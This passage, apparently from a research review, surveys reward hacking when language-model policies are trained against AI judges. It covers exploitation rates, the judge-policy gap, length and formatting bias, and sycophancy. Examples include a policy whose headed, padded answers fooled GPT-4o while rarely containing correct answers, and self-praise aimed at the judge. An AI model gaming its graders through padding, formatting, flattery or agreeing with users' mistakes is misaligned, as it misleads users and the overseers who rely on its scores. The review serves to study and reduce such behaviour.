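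The experiment also shows how a developer can mistake exploitation for learning. Accuracy on the answers sampled during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. Under the 7-billion-parameter judge, for example, the smaller policy's accuracy rose from 0.23 to 0.47. Those answers were sampled with some randomness. When Wang instead scored the policy's most likely answer to each held-out problem, accuracy barely changed. In the four pairings with rising accuracy that Wang checked at step 50, most of the gain came from the policy giving its usual answers more consistently.

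### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared two judges on open-ended medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model of unpublished size. The strong judge was gpt-oss-120b, which is too large to count as a small judge. The policy was Qwen 2.5 7B, and a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) served as the gold standard.

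Mahmoud and colleagues wanted to separate real improvement from exploitation, since a rising reward usually contains both. Every 25 steps they looked at the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited at the previous check, and computed

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel models reject / weight of all new credits

A rate of zero means every new credit is accepted by at least one panel model, and a rate of one means the whole panel rejects all of them. Because rejection has to be unanimous, the measure probably understates how many credits are wrong.

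Under GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. Under gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions, with no upward trend. The policy trained against this stronger judge still learned some things that the panel rejected.

The exploitation rate may rise because the policy is getting better at exploitation, or because it is running out of real improvements and false credits make up more of the remaining gains. In either case, the policy trained against GPT-4o-mini eventually got worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained against gpt-oss-120b kept its gains to the end.

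The two judges differed much less in static accuracy than in how much they were exploited, so optimization seems to magnify differences that look modest on a test set. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria, two to four times the figures for gpt-oss-120b. Over the training runs, it gave about seven times as many false credits that the panel unanimously rejected as gpt-oss-120b did. The judges were closer still when measured against human experts. On a 100-point accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally, GPT-4o-mini scored 76 on medical answers and gpt-oss-120b scored 80, about the same as the panel models.

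Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits into three recurring errors:

- Partial satisfaction (36%). The criterion has several parts and the judge credits an answer that meets only some of them, such as one that names a drug but not its dose.
- Treating the implicit as explicit (35%). The judge credits something that the answer never states, because it can be inferred.
- Imprecise matching (29%). The judge credits an answer that is on the right topic but does not make the required claim.

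The mix of error types hardly changed during training and was nearly the same for both judges. The weak judge made the same kinds of errors more often, which suggests that a stronger judge makes these errors less often but does not eliminate any kind. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, so they could not estimate how much the results vary between runs.

### The case for the gap

The evidence so far favors assessing a judge by how well it distinguishes good responses from bad ones. The rival view is that a judge is weak only relative to a policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) write in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that reward hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy."

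There are good reasons to believe this. A judge that can solve a problem itself can compare the policy's answer with its own. If the policy can do things the judge cannot, it will make some errors that the judge has no way to notice. A stronger policy may also be better at finding the judge's errors. As described earlier, quality peaked after fewer steps for Raychev and colleagues' larger policies, which points the same way. Gao and colleagues found no such effect, but as Wang points out, they said this contradicted other internal findings.

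Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a formal version. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a model trying to get past it, and give each an Elo rating for that game. In the terms used here,

P(judge wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_policy − E_judge)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. If the policy leads by 400 points, the judge wins one time in eleven.

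These ratings are for the oversight game alone. Engels and colleagues propose that each rises in a straight line with general ability, g, between a floor and a ceiling. In that middle range, E_judge = a + m·g_judge and E_policy = b + k·g_policy, which makes the judge's lead

E_judge − E_policy = (a − b) + m·g_judge − k·g_policy

If m and k are equal, the lead depends only on the gap in general ability, as in the gap account. If k is zero, the lead depends on the judge's general ability and not the policy's. The model is therefore consistent with both views, and which is right depends on how much general ability helps a policy fool a judge.

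Engels and colleagues estimated the slopes from games between language models and found that they varied by game. When models debated questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no harder to judge. In a game about hiding a flaw in a computer program, stronger attackers won more often because they produced a working flaw more often, but their working flaws were no harder to detect. These results give the gap account less support than the general framework does. They also come from prompted models, none of which was trained against its overseer. A policy that has adapted to one judge over hundreds of training steps could behave differently.

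Changing only the judge cannot show whether exploitation depends on the judge's quality or on the gap between judge and policy. Kenton and colleagues, for example, saw faster exploitation when they weakened a frozen judge, but this both lowered the judge's quality and widened the gap.

### Attempts to separate judge quality from the gap

Separating the two requires pairings in which the better judge has the smaller lead over its policy. Wang chose two such comparisons in advance, defining the gap as

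gap = logit(judge's AUC) − logit(policy's accuracy), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

In the first comparison, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a lead of 2.40 over the 0.5-billion-parameter policy, while the 7-billion-parameter judge had a lead of 1.49 over the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Despite its larger lead, the 3-billion-parameter judge was fooled sooner and more often. Its fooled fraction reached one half after about 26 steps, compared with about 90 for the 7-billion-parameter judge, and ended up twice as high. The gap account predicts that it would have taken at least as long to be fooled. The second comparison, with smaller judges, came out the same way.

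Mahmoud and colleagues also varied the size of the policy, keeping GPT-4o-mini as the judge and repeating the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. As with the 7-billion-parameter policy, the exploitation rate began near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger policies wrote better answers by the panel's standard, but the share of their new credits that was false grew at a similar pace.

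These results count against a simple version of the gap account but don't refute it, and Wang says explicitly that 12 pairings cannot settle the question. With only two policies, the second term in the gap formula takes only two values. The gap and the AUC therefore rank the judges identically among pairings that share a policy, and only the contrast between the two policies, both small models, can distinguish the two measures. The fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.30 with the gap and −0.69 with AUC, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The true uncertainty is larger because the pairings share judges and policies.

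AUC also depends on the policy being graded. Wang computed it on each policy's own answers, and all four judges that graded both policies did worse on the larger one. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge had an AUC of 0.740 on the smaller policy's answers and 0.677 on the larger one's. AUC, used here to measure judge quality, therefore already partly reflects what the gap account describes, a stronger policy whose errors are harder to spot. Even so, the larger policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge less than the smaller policy did, and the 1.5-billion-parameter one about equally.

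The most serious limitation is that Wang's judges were almost all at least as large as the policy, while the gap account is mainly about weaker judges. The one exception was Qwen 3 0.6B, which judged the 1.5-billion-parameter policy. It could solve 58.5% of the held-out problems, against 61% for the policy, so it was smaller but almost as capable. Its fooled fraction was 0.98, compared with 0.97 for a judge of the policy's own size. These fractions show no sign of a gap effect, but both are so close to 1 that an effect had very little room to appear.

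A convincing test would use several policies that clearly outperform their judges, with the same gaps at different levels of quality. Until someone runs this test, it remains plausible that the gap to the policy makes a judge weak when the policy is the better model, which is the case that matters most to developers who want to train new models with old, cheap ones.

### Predicting exploitation before training

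Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, suggests a third account, in which the severity of exploitation depends on how lenient the judge is and how often the policy is wrong. Let A be the policy's accuracy and FNR the share of right answers that the judge rejects. Then

acceptance rate − A = (1 − A)·FPR − A·FNR ≤ 1 − A

The difference on the left measures how far the judge overstates the policy's accuracy. It cannot exceed the policy's error rate, because the judge can overstate accuracy only by accepting wrong answers.

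Zhou tested this by having models judge their own answers, so the policy and the judge were always the same size. A Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters answered GSM8K problems without being allowed to reason first, which limited its accuracy to 0.21. After two rounds of DPO on its own verdicts, it accepted 94% of its answers while its accuracy stayed at 0.20, a difference of 0.74 out of a possible 0.79. When the model could reason first, on a related set of problems, its accuracy was 0.84 and the difference was only 0.09. A size gap therefore cannot explain why the two results differed so much.

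On a fixed set of tasks, a more capable policy makes fewer errors and so has less to exploit, contrary to one implication of the gap account. But developers tend to give stronger policies harder tasks, so they can still make errors. For essays or advice, where no answer is simply correct, it is unclear what an error rate would mean.

The same experiment gives a reason not to rely on size alone. Larger Qwen judges, which were not used in the training, also became more likely to accept the policy's wrong answers. The share they accepted rose from 59% to 83% for a judge with 8 billion parameters, and from 57% to 77% for one with 14 billion.

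Zhou proposes a risk score, FPR × (1 − A), that a developer can compute before any training, given a sample of the policy's answers and a way to tell which are wrong. For the 4-billion-parameter model above, the score is 0.65 × 0.79 = 0.51. In Wang's first eight pairings, the score had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the eventual fooled fraction, somewhat better than AUC's 0.76.

Rankings of this kind may not hold up on new judges. Another measure, based on how quickly the chance of a correct answer rises with the judge's raw score, did better on those eight pairings, at 0.95. But when Wang fixed the prediction formula in advance and tested it on three new judges, this measure's average error in predicting the fooled fraction was 0.19, compared with 0.10 for AUC. Three judges are too few to show that AUC is the better predictor, since a random guess would put them in the right order one time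 in six. Zhou's score did not get its own blind test.

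## Verbosity and formatting

Verbosity is length that adds no value to an answer. Formatting bias is a preference for lists, headings or bold text over plain prose with the same content. Small judges are not the only ones that favor verbose or formatted answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports that human evaluators, GPT-4 and the top-ranked reward models of the time strongly preferred lists, links, bold text and emojis.

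These biases are hard to remove because length and structure often make an answer better. Suppose someone asks how to reset a home router. One answer is "Hold down the reset button." Another gives five numbered steps and warns that a reset erases the Wi-Fi password. The second answer is better, and a judge that has learned only to favor long numbered answers will pick it. The same judge will also pick five numbered steps that repeat one another. If most of the long answers in a test set are useful, this judge will look accurate, and removing its preference for length may make it less accurate.

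### How a small skew becomes a strong preference

Judges' bias toward longer answers begins in the data they learn from. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examined three preference datasets. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of pairs in WebGPT, where people compared answers to questions; 60% in Stack, where upvotes on technical forums decided the winner; and 63% in RLCD, where a model was told to write better and worse replies.

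A skew of this size can still produce a large bias. Suppose an answer 50 words longer than its rival wins 56% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its score is ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24 higher. If the judge's score keeps rising in proportion to length, an answer 500 words longer scores 2.4 higher and has a 92% chance of winning, even if no pair in the training data differs by 500 words.

Judges also seem to rely on length more than the data justify, because length is easy to learn. Singhal and colleagues tracked how confidently their reward models ranked each training pair and found that confidence was low for most pairs. The pairs the models ranked confidently and correctly were mostly ones where the longer answer had won, and nearly all their confident mistakes were on pairs where the shorter answer had won.

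The shortcut doesn't require a biased judge. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) studied DPO data in which the larger of two models always wrote the preferred answer and the smaller one the rejected answer, with no judge involved. If the larger model uses some feature, such as headings, in a share p of its answers and the smaller one in a share q, then someone who sees only that feature can guess the preferred answer with accuracy

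1/2 + |p − q|/2

If 70% of one model's answers have headings and 30% of the other's do, guessing which model wrote an answer by whether it has headings is right 70% of the time, and more data from the same two models doesn't change that. For one pair of models, a simple classifier given only formatting features perfectly separated preferred from rejected answers to grade-school math problems.

Policies of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained on such data learned to tell preferred from rejected answers more accurately than policies trained on data from many models, but did worse on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues think the policies exploited the shortcut, although they didn't test this by changing the formatting directly. Drawing the answers from nine models, still without a judge, improved average benchmark results for three of the four policies.

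Training then amplifies whatever the judge has learned. When a policy's answers to a prompt are about equally good, length or formatting can decide which one the judge ranks first, and GRPO's normalization can reward a small lead in score as strongly as a large one.

*From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased examples making up less than 1% of the training data gave a reward model a significant format bias, and that both best-of-n and iterated DPO easily exploited such biases. The paper's explanation is that changing an answer's format is usually easier than improving its quality.

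### How much of the improvement was length

Before 2023, researchers often noticed that answers grew longer during training but mostly dismissed this as a side effect. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the improvement came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies with PPO against pointwise reward models of the same size, one for each dataset. They then grouped answers by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and measured how much the reward rose within each group. The rest of the increase came from writing longer answers.

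| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of reward with length, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting policy, reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting policy, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

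On WebGPT, almost the entire gain in reward came from longer answers. Stack is the exception, partly because its answers were already near the length limit before training.

The last row comes from a second experiment, in which Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

This reward peaks at a target length somewhat above the starting average. It improved the policies about as much as the learned reward models did. OpenAI models determined the win rates by comparing answers in pairs, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these evaluators may themselves favor longer answers.

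Answer length alone can't explain the win rate of a policy trained only to write longer answers. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers from the starting policy averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time, while the trained policy's answers averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the policy had to reach the target length by being more descriptive. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. Some of the added length was apparently useful, even though the policy was rewarded only for length.

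### Testing one feature at a time

In ordinary answers, length usually comes with detail, effort and much else, so a correlation between length and a judge's scores can't show whether the judge favors length itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) built pairs of answers meant to differ in only one feature: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or flattery.

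To build each pair, Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to strengthen the feature, for example making it longer while changing nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature. They compared the two rewrites, not the original, so that both would have any side effects of rewriting. They used 100 questions per feature. For length, structure and jargon, the questions came from users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Three people judged each pair by majority vote.

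The judges were four pointwise reward models with 2, 3, 8 and 27 billion parameters, all trained on the same collection of preference data, and three large commercial models that compared the answers in pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues report two measures for each feature:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which a judge prefers the answer with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the judge's choice differs from the human majority.

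On average, the reward models preferred the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people. They preferred the answer with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. The reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time on both jargon and vagueness. Their miscalibration averaged 39.4% across all five features. The large pairwise judges also differed from people, with some of the largest gaps on length and vagueness.

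With lists, however, the reward models preferred the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs, people preferred it at about the same rate, and miscalibration was only 12.6%. The models' preference was therefore mostly right for these questions, though a developer who saw only the 89.5% figure might conclude that they had a severe formatting bias.

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced the preferences to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. On the rewritten pairs, the features correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. These results fit the account of a small skew that grows. But the rise from 65.5% to 89.5% for lists isn't evidence of error, because people also preferred lists more strongly once other differences between the answers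 were gone.

The figures for length warrant caution, partly because the rewriting sometimes changed more than length. In a sample pair about exercise, the longer version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day, which is useful information. People also often disagreed about which answer was better. The agreement rate for length was 71.9%, on a scale where a unanimous verdict counts as 100% and a two-to-one verdict as 67%, so only about one pair in six was unanimous. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be noise in the human majority.

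### Three rounds against PairRM

Repeated training shows what happens when a policy has time to adapt to such preferences. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral policy for three rounds against PairRM, the pairwise ranker with 0.4 billion parameters, using three training methods. Let a be the winner's term in the DPO loss, β log(π(w)/π_ref(w)), and let b be the loser's. For one pair with a clear winner, the losses are

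DPO: −log σ(a − b)

IPO: (a − b − 1)²

SPPO: (a − 1/2)² + (b + 1/2)²

DPO keeps rewarding a wider gap between the winning and losing answers. IPO (identity preference optimization) aims for a gap of fixed size. Wu and colleagues' self-play method, SPPO, sets a separate target for each answer, so the winner has to become more likely and the loser less likely.

They measured the results on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Turbo judges the policy's answers to 805 prompts against a fixed set of answers. Because GPT-4 Turbo favors long answers, the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the policy would win if both answers were equally long. GSM8K accuracy needs no judge because the math problems have an answer key.

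| Policy | Length by round (characters) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,676 | 17.1 | 41.9 |
| Iterated DPO | 1,723 → 2,028 → 2,189 | 23.8 → 24.2 → 22.3 | 40.3 → 40.0 → 32.3 |
| Iterated IPO | 1,693 → 2,660 → 2,760 | 23.8 → 21.1 → 20.1 | 43.8 → 39.2 → 37.5 |
| SPPO | 1,855 → 2,019 → 2,163 | 24.8 → 26.9 → 28.5 | 43.8 → 44.4 → 42.7 |

DPO and IPO follow the pattern of overoptimization. Their length-controlled win rates rose and then fell, and their math accuracy ended well below its starting point. PairRM's rankings did not show this decline, because with every method the model ranked each round's policy above the previous one. In the final round it even ranked the IPO policy above the SPPO policy, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a bias toward length.

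Length growth alone is a poor measure of how much a policy has exploited its judge. Wu and colleagues contrast the moderate growth in their SPPO policy's answer length with the 2,736 characters reached by another group's DPO policy, which was also trained against PairRM. But their own DPO policy ended within 26 characters of the SPPO policy's answer length, and its math accuracy was 10 points lower.

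Wu and colleagues also argue that SPPO didn't overoptimize, because using PairRM to pick the best of 16 answers still raised the final policy's win rate. Doing the same with the other group's DPO policy raised its win rate by almost as much, so the result doesn't distinguish the two methods.

In that test, when PairRM chose among 16 answers from the untrained Mistral policy, the average length fell from 1,676 to 1,529 characters. A ranker with a simple preference for length would have raised it. PairRM's preferences may change as the policy's answers change, or the training method may cause some of the growth in length.

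Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found evidence in *AIPO* that the judge isn't the only cause of longer answers. They trained the same Mistral model with DPO on PairRM's verdicts, changing only where the training answers came from. The trained policy averaged 1,623 characters per answer when it learned from other models' answers and 2,198 when it learned from its own. More rounds of training increased the length further. They suggest that a policy's own answers to a prompt are so alike that DPO exaggerates the differences between them, which makes later answers longer and less informative.

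Shen and colleagues tried SimPO, a relative of DPO that divides each answer's log-probability by its length to discourage verbosity. In repeated training, it produced much longer answers than the other methods they compared.

### Adding a length term to DPO

Larger judges don't prevent this growth. In *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a 34-billion-parameter pointwise reward model. After three rounds of ordinary iterated DPO, the policy's answers averaged about 5,600 characters, roughly four times their starting length, and contained meaningless repetition.

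The length-regularized version adds a term to the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β · preference gap + α · (winner's length − loser's length) )

The preference gap is the bracketed quantity in the ordinary DPO loss. The policy learns less from pairs where the winner is longer, because the added term already accounts for part of the preference, and more from pairs where the winner is shorter. Liu, Zhou and colleagues set α to 0.02 per token, so a response 50 tokens longer than the other starts with a lead of 1, or a 73% chance of winning, before the policy has changed.

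The first training round had no length penalty, since answers of about 2,000 characters were normal for good models. The second and third rounds added one, and average length stayed almost flat, at 2,058, 1,938 and 2,045 characters. The final policy had a length-controlled win rate of 50.5%, compared with 45.5% for ordinary iterated DPO.

The length-regularized policy still got worse at math. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third, so something other than growing verbosity caused the decline.

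### A format that fooled GPT-4o

In *When the Judge Gets Played*, Su (2026) reports the clearest case of formatting exploitation, discovered by accident while training policies to answer questions from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. GPT-4o, acting as a pointwise judge, was given the question, the correct answer and the policy's answer, and decided whether the policy was right. GPT-4o's size is unpublished, but it is not a small judge, so stronger judges can also be exploited through formatting, even with the correct answer in the prompt.

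Su ran 16 combinations of policy and training data with GRPO. In one of them, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 policy made no visible progress for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had never trained on, jumped from about 5% to about 95% according to GPT-4o, the judge it had trained against.

Su then checked whether the policy's answers contained the correct answer or its main words. On a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the policy's answers, but only 6.7% of all the policy's answers contained the correct one. About 85% of the accepted answers did not contain it. Before training, GPT-4o accepted 5.3% of the policy's answers and 8.0% contained the correct one, so training taught the policy no new facts. Su doesn't explain why the 31.3% acceptance rate is so much lower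 than the 95% on the training curve.

The policy had learned a style. On HotpotQA, 59% of its answers had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run, and 55% had a section of invented "Key context," compared with at most 13%. Its answers were also much longer. GPT-4o gave 95 to 97% of the answers the same grade in all five of Su's repeat gradings, so its grading was not simply erratic.

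To test whether formatting alone could produce the effect, Su had GPT-4o add headings and bullets to answers from several policies without changing their content. Acceptance of the untrained policy's SimpleQA answers rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. On HotpotQA, reformatting raised the untrained policy's score by 7.3 points but lowered the exploiting policy's by 4, perhaps because that policy's original style already suited the judge better.

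This test isn't conclusive, because GPT-4o knows many of the answers and could have corrected some errors as it rewrote. Su doesn't report how many of the reformatted answers contained the correct one. When a stronger model did the reformatting, the untrained policy's score rose further, to 20.0%, as would be expected if the rewriting corrected some errors. The 85% figure doesn't have this problem, because it comes from the policy's own answers.

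Su later replaced the judge's long instructions, full of worked examples and special cases, with a five-line prompt asking whether the two answers meant the same thing. The problem has not recurred in many further runs. But it had appeared in only one of the first 16, and at that rate a dozen runs in a row would be clean by chance 46% of the time. Su doesn't give the number of later runs, so it is hard to say how much the new prompt helped.

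### Penalties, balanced data and controlled win rates

The obvious remedy is to penalize longer answers in the reward. Singhal and colleagues tried this and several other ways of limiting length with PPO, but none worked on all three datasets. With the length penalty, the reward did not rise during training on WebGPT and Stack. On RLCD, the penalty shortened answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but they won only 44% of comparisons with answers from ordinary PPO. Tripling the KL penalty cut WebGPT answers from 230 to 120 tokens, with a win rate of 45%. Rescaling the rewards cut them to 128 tokens with a win rate of 49%, which is almost no loss by that measure.

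A second approach is to remove the skew toward longer answers from the judge's training data. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. This worked well on Stack, where the correlation between reward and length disappeared, and the policy's answers became shorter than before training and beat those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the judge's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than chance, which suggests it had learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

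Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples that penalize unwanted features. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs for each feature. When they combined the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, the models' preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, closer to the human rate of 33.7%. Accuracy on a standard reward model benchmark dropped by only about 0.9%.

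Agreement with people improved less than these figures suggest. Training on the length pairs alone lowered miscalibration on length by 3.4 points, but the 95% interval ran from a fall of 17.8 points to a rise of 11.0. For lists, where the judges had already matched people, the same treatment raised miscalibration from 12.6% to 17.3%, and the reward models had learned to avoid lists that people wanted. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a policy against the corrected judges, so their results show that the judges' preferences changed on a fixed test, but not whether a policy would exploit the judges less.

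Other corrections change only the evaluation, not what the policy learns. Length-controlled win rates adjust for response length. Chatbot Arena's style control does the same for features such as headings, lists and bold text, by estimating their effect on people's votes and removing it from the rankings. Both methods can expose a misleading improvement. After three rounds of ordinary iterated DPO, the policy that Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained had a raw win rate of 57.6%, 12 points above its length-controlled rate.

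Answers can be verbose despite a good length-controlled win rate, because that rate estimates how they would compare at equal length, and users read them at their actual length. The same policy's controlled rate was still far above the 29.6% it had after a single round of DPO, even though its answers had become far too long. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts, its win rate had fallen from 22.1% to 18.1%.

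### When suppressing one bias strengthens another

Even a penalty that shortens answers as intended can make them worse in other ways. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO against a pointwise reward model with 8 billion parameters, using

reward = judge's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

The experiment tested three penalty strengths (λ = 0, 4 and 8), with four runs of each. Going from no penalty to the strongest one cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. But on TriviaQA, where the policy has to produce the answer itself, accuracy fell from 0.56 to 0.41. The policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and became a worse guide to whether it was right.

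Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty made training push the model toward confidence instead of length, which they call reward bias substitution. Expressions of doubt take up words, so a length penalty discourages them, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

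The experiment gives better evidence that a strong penalty lowers accuracy than that substitution is the cause. Accuracy might fall simply because the policy leaves out useful material, which would be overcorrection. The rise in confidence points to substitution, but at 0.04 it seems small beside the loss of accuracy, and the experiment didn't vary the judge's preference for confidence separately.

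Their broader argument concerns how researchers check such fixes. A typical correction measures, on a fixed set of answers, how strongly the judge's score depends on length, and subtracts that effect:

corrected score = score − g · length

Here g is the slope of the score with respect to length, holding other measured features constant. Because of how g is calculated, the corrected score does not depend on length across the answers used to calculate it. But the policy will train on its own answers, where the effect of length and its relation to other features may differ.

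Lamparth and colleagues prove that a score computed only on a fixed test set cannot determine whether a correction worked. They construct four cases with the same judge, correction and test answers but different starting policies. After training, one policy improves without picking up a new bias, another improves but picks one up, a third swaps one bias for another and gets worse, and the last gets worse through overcorrection. All four cases look identical on the test set, even to someone who knows the true quality of every answer in it.

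A length correction can nearly remove the correlation between score and length across prompts and still leave a judge biased among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers best-of-n selection compares. Lamparth and colleagues applied a published correction to five pointwise reward models and used them for best-of-n selection. Across all AlpacaEval prompts together, the average strength of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, four of the five models now preferred shorter answers, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length bias in either direction. On GSM8K, all five preferred longer answers, four of them more strongly than before the correction. In one case, the accuracy of the selected math answers fell by 3.6 points.

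Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. Twelve reported an improved policy but did not track enough other features to rule out a new bias. None of the 30 measured whether the policy had become more confident. Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a correction with best-of-n or a short training run on at least two starting policies, and recording length, confidence, flattery and correctness each time. These tests cannot rule out biases in features that were not measured.

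## Sycophancy and convincing wrong answers

Length and headings are easy to measure, but some other ways of winning a judge's approval are visible only to someone who knows the right answer. Suppose a user says a coat costs £80 after a 20% discount, guesses that the original price was £96, and asks whether that is right. The correct answer is £100, but a policy can give a wrong answer in several ways that a judge might reward.

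Sycophancy means agreeing with the user's mistaken view: "Yes, £96 is right, and you worked it out well." Self-praise is aimed at the judge: "The original price was £96. This answer is complete, accurate and carefully checked." A convincing error comes with plausible reasoning: "20% of £80 is £16, and £80 + £16 = £96." The arithmetic is correct, but the shop took 20% off the original price, not the £80 sale price.

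A single answer can agree with the user's guess, end with self-praise, and contain a convincing error, but each of these exploits a different weakness in the judge. Deleting the user's guess from the prompt should remove the sycophancy, and deleting the answer's last sentence removes the self-praise. The convincing error remains after both changes, and a judge can catch it only by checking the reasoning.

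### The preference model behind Claude 2

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) is the best-known early study of how judges reward sycophancy. Its main judge was a pointwise preference model of unpublished size that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2.

They first looked for sycophancy in the human choices used to train such judges. GPT-4 labeled 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's preference data on 23 features, and a statistical model used the labels to predict which answer people had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. However, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%, and people also favored truthful answers. As with length, a judge trained on such data starts with a slight bias toward answers that match the user's beliefs.

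Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and compared answers that agreed with the user to ones that corrected the user. The preference model scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction higher than the sycophantic answer when the correction explained why the user was wrong, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

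The 95% figure probably overstates the effect of agreeing with the user. The bare corrections gave no details, while another preference model had selected each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts, so some of the margin may come from detail and polish. The comparison with explained corrections is fairer.

Crowd workers without internet access compared the sycophantic answers with the corrections that included explanations. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were judging responses to someone else's mistaken belief, which should have made it easier for them to choose the truth.

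Optimizing against the preference model had mixed effects. Using it to choose the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 made the answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to give warmer feedback on writing that the user claimed to like. The preference model was the same in both cases, so its effect on repeating mistakes depended on the starting policy and the training method.

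When Sharma and colleagues began the conversation with a request for truthful answers, the same preference model consistently selected less sycophantic answers. In a best-of-n test with 4,096 samples from a policy instructed to be sycophantic, the ordinary preference model still chose sycophantic answers for about 75% of the hardest misconceptions, compared with about 25% for an ideal judge that always preferred a truthful answer when there was one.

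### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They start from training with a KL penalty of strength λ. The ideal solution multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(r/λ), where r is its score, and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If every answer to a prompt either agrees with the user's mistake or corrects it, their result amounts to

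odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (average of e^(r/λ) over agreeing answers) / (average of e^(r/λ) over correcting answers)

Both averages are over the starting policy's answers. Suppose that policy agrees 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 higher than every correcting one. Training raises the agreement rate to 29% with λ = 1, and to 65% with a weaker penalty, λ = 0.25. A policy that started at 1% would reach only 7% under the weaker penalty, because it had much less sycophancy to amplify. If the correcting answers score higher, the same training reduces sycophancy.

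A few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can increase sycophancy even when corrections score better on average, because the exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores. This effect grows as λ shrinks.

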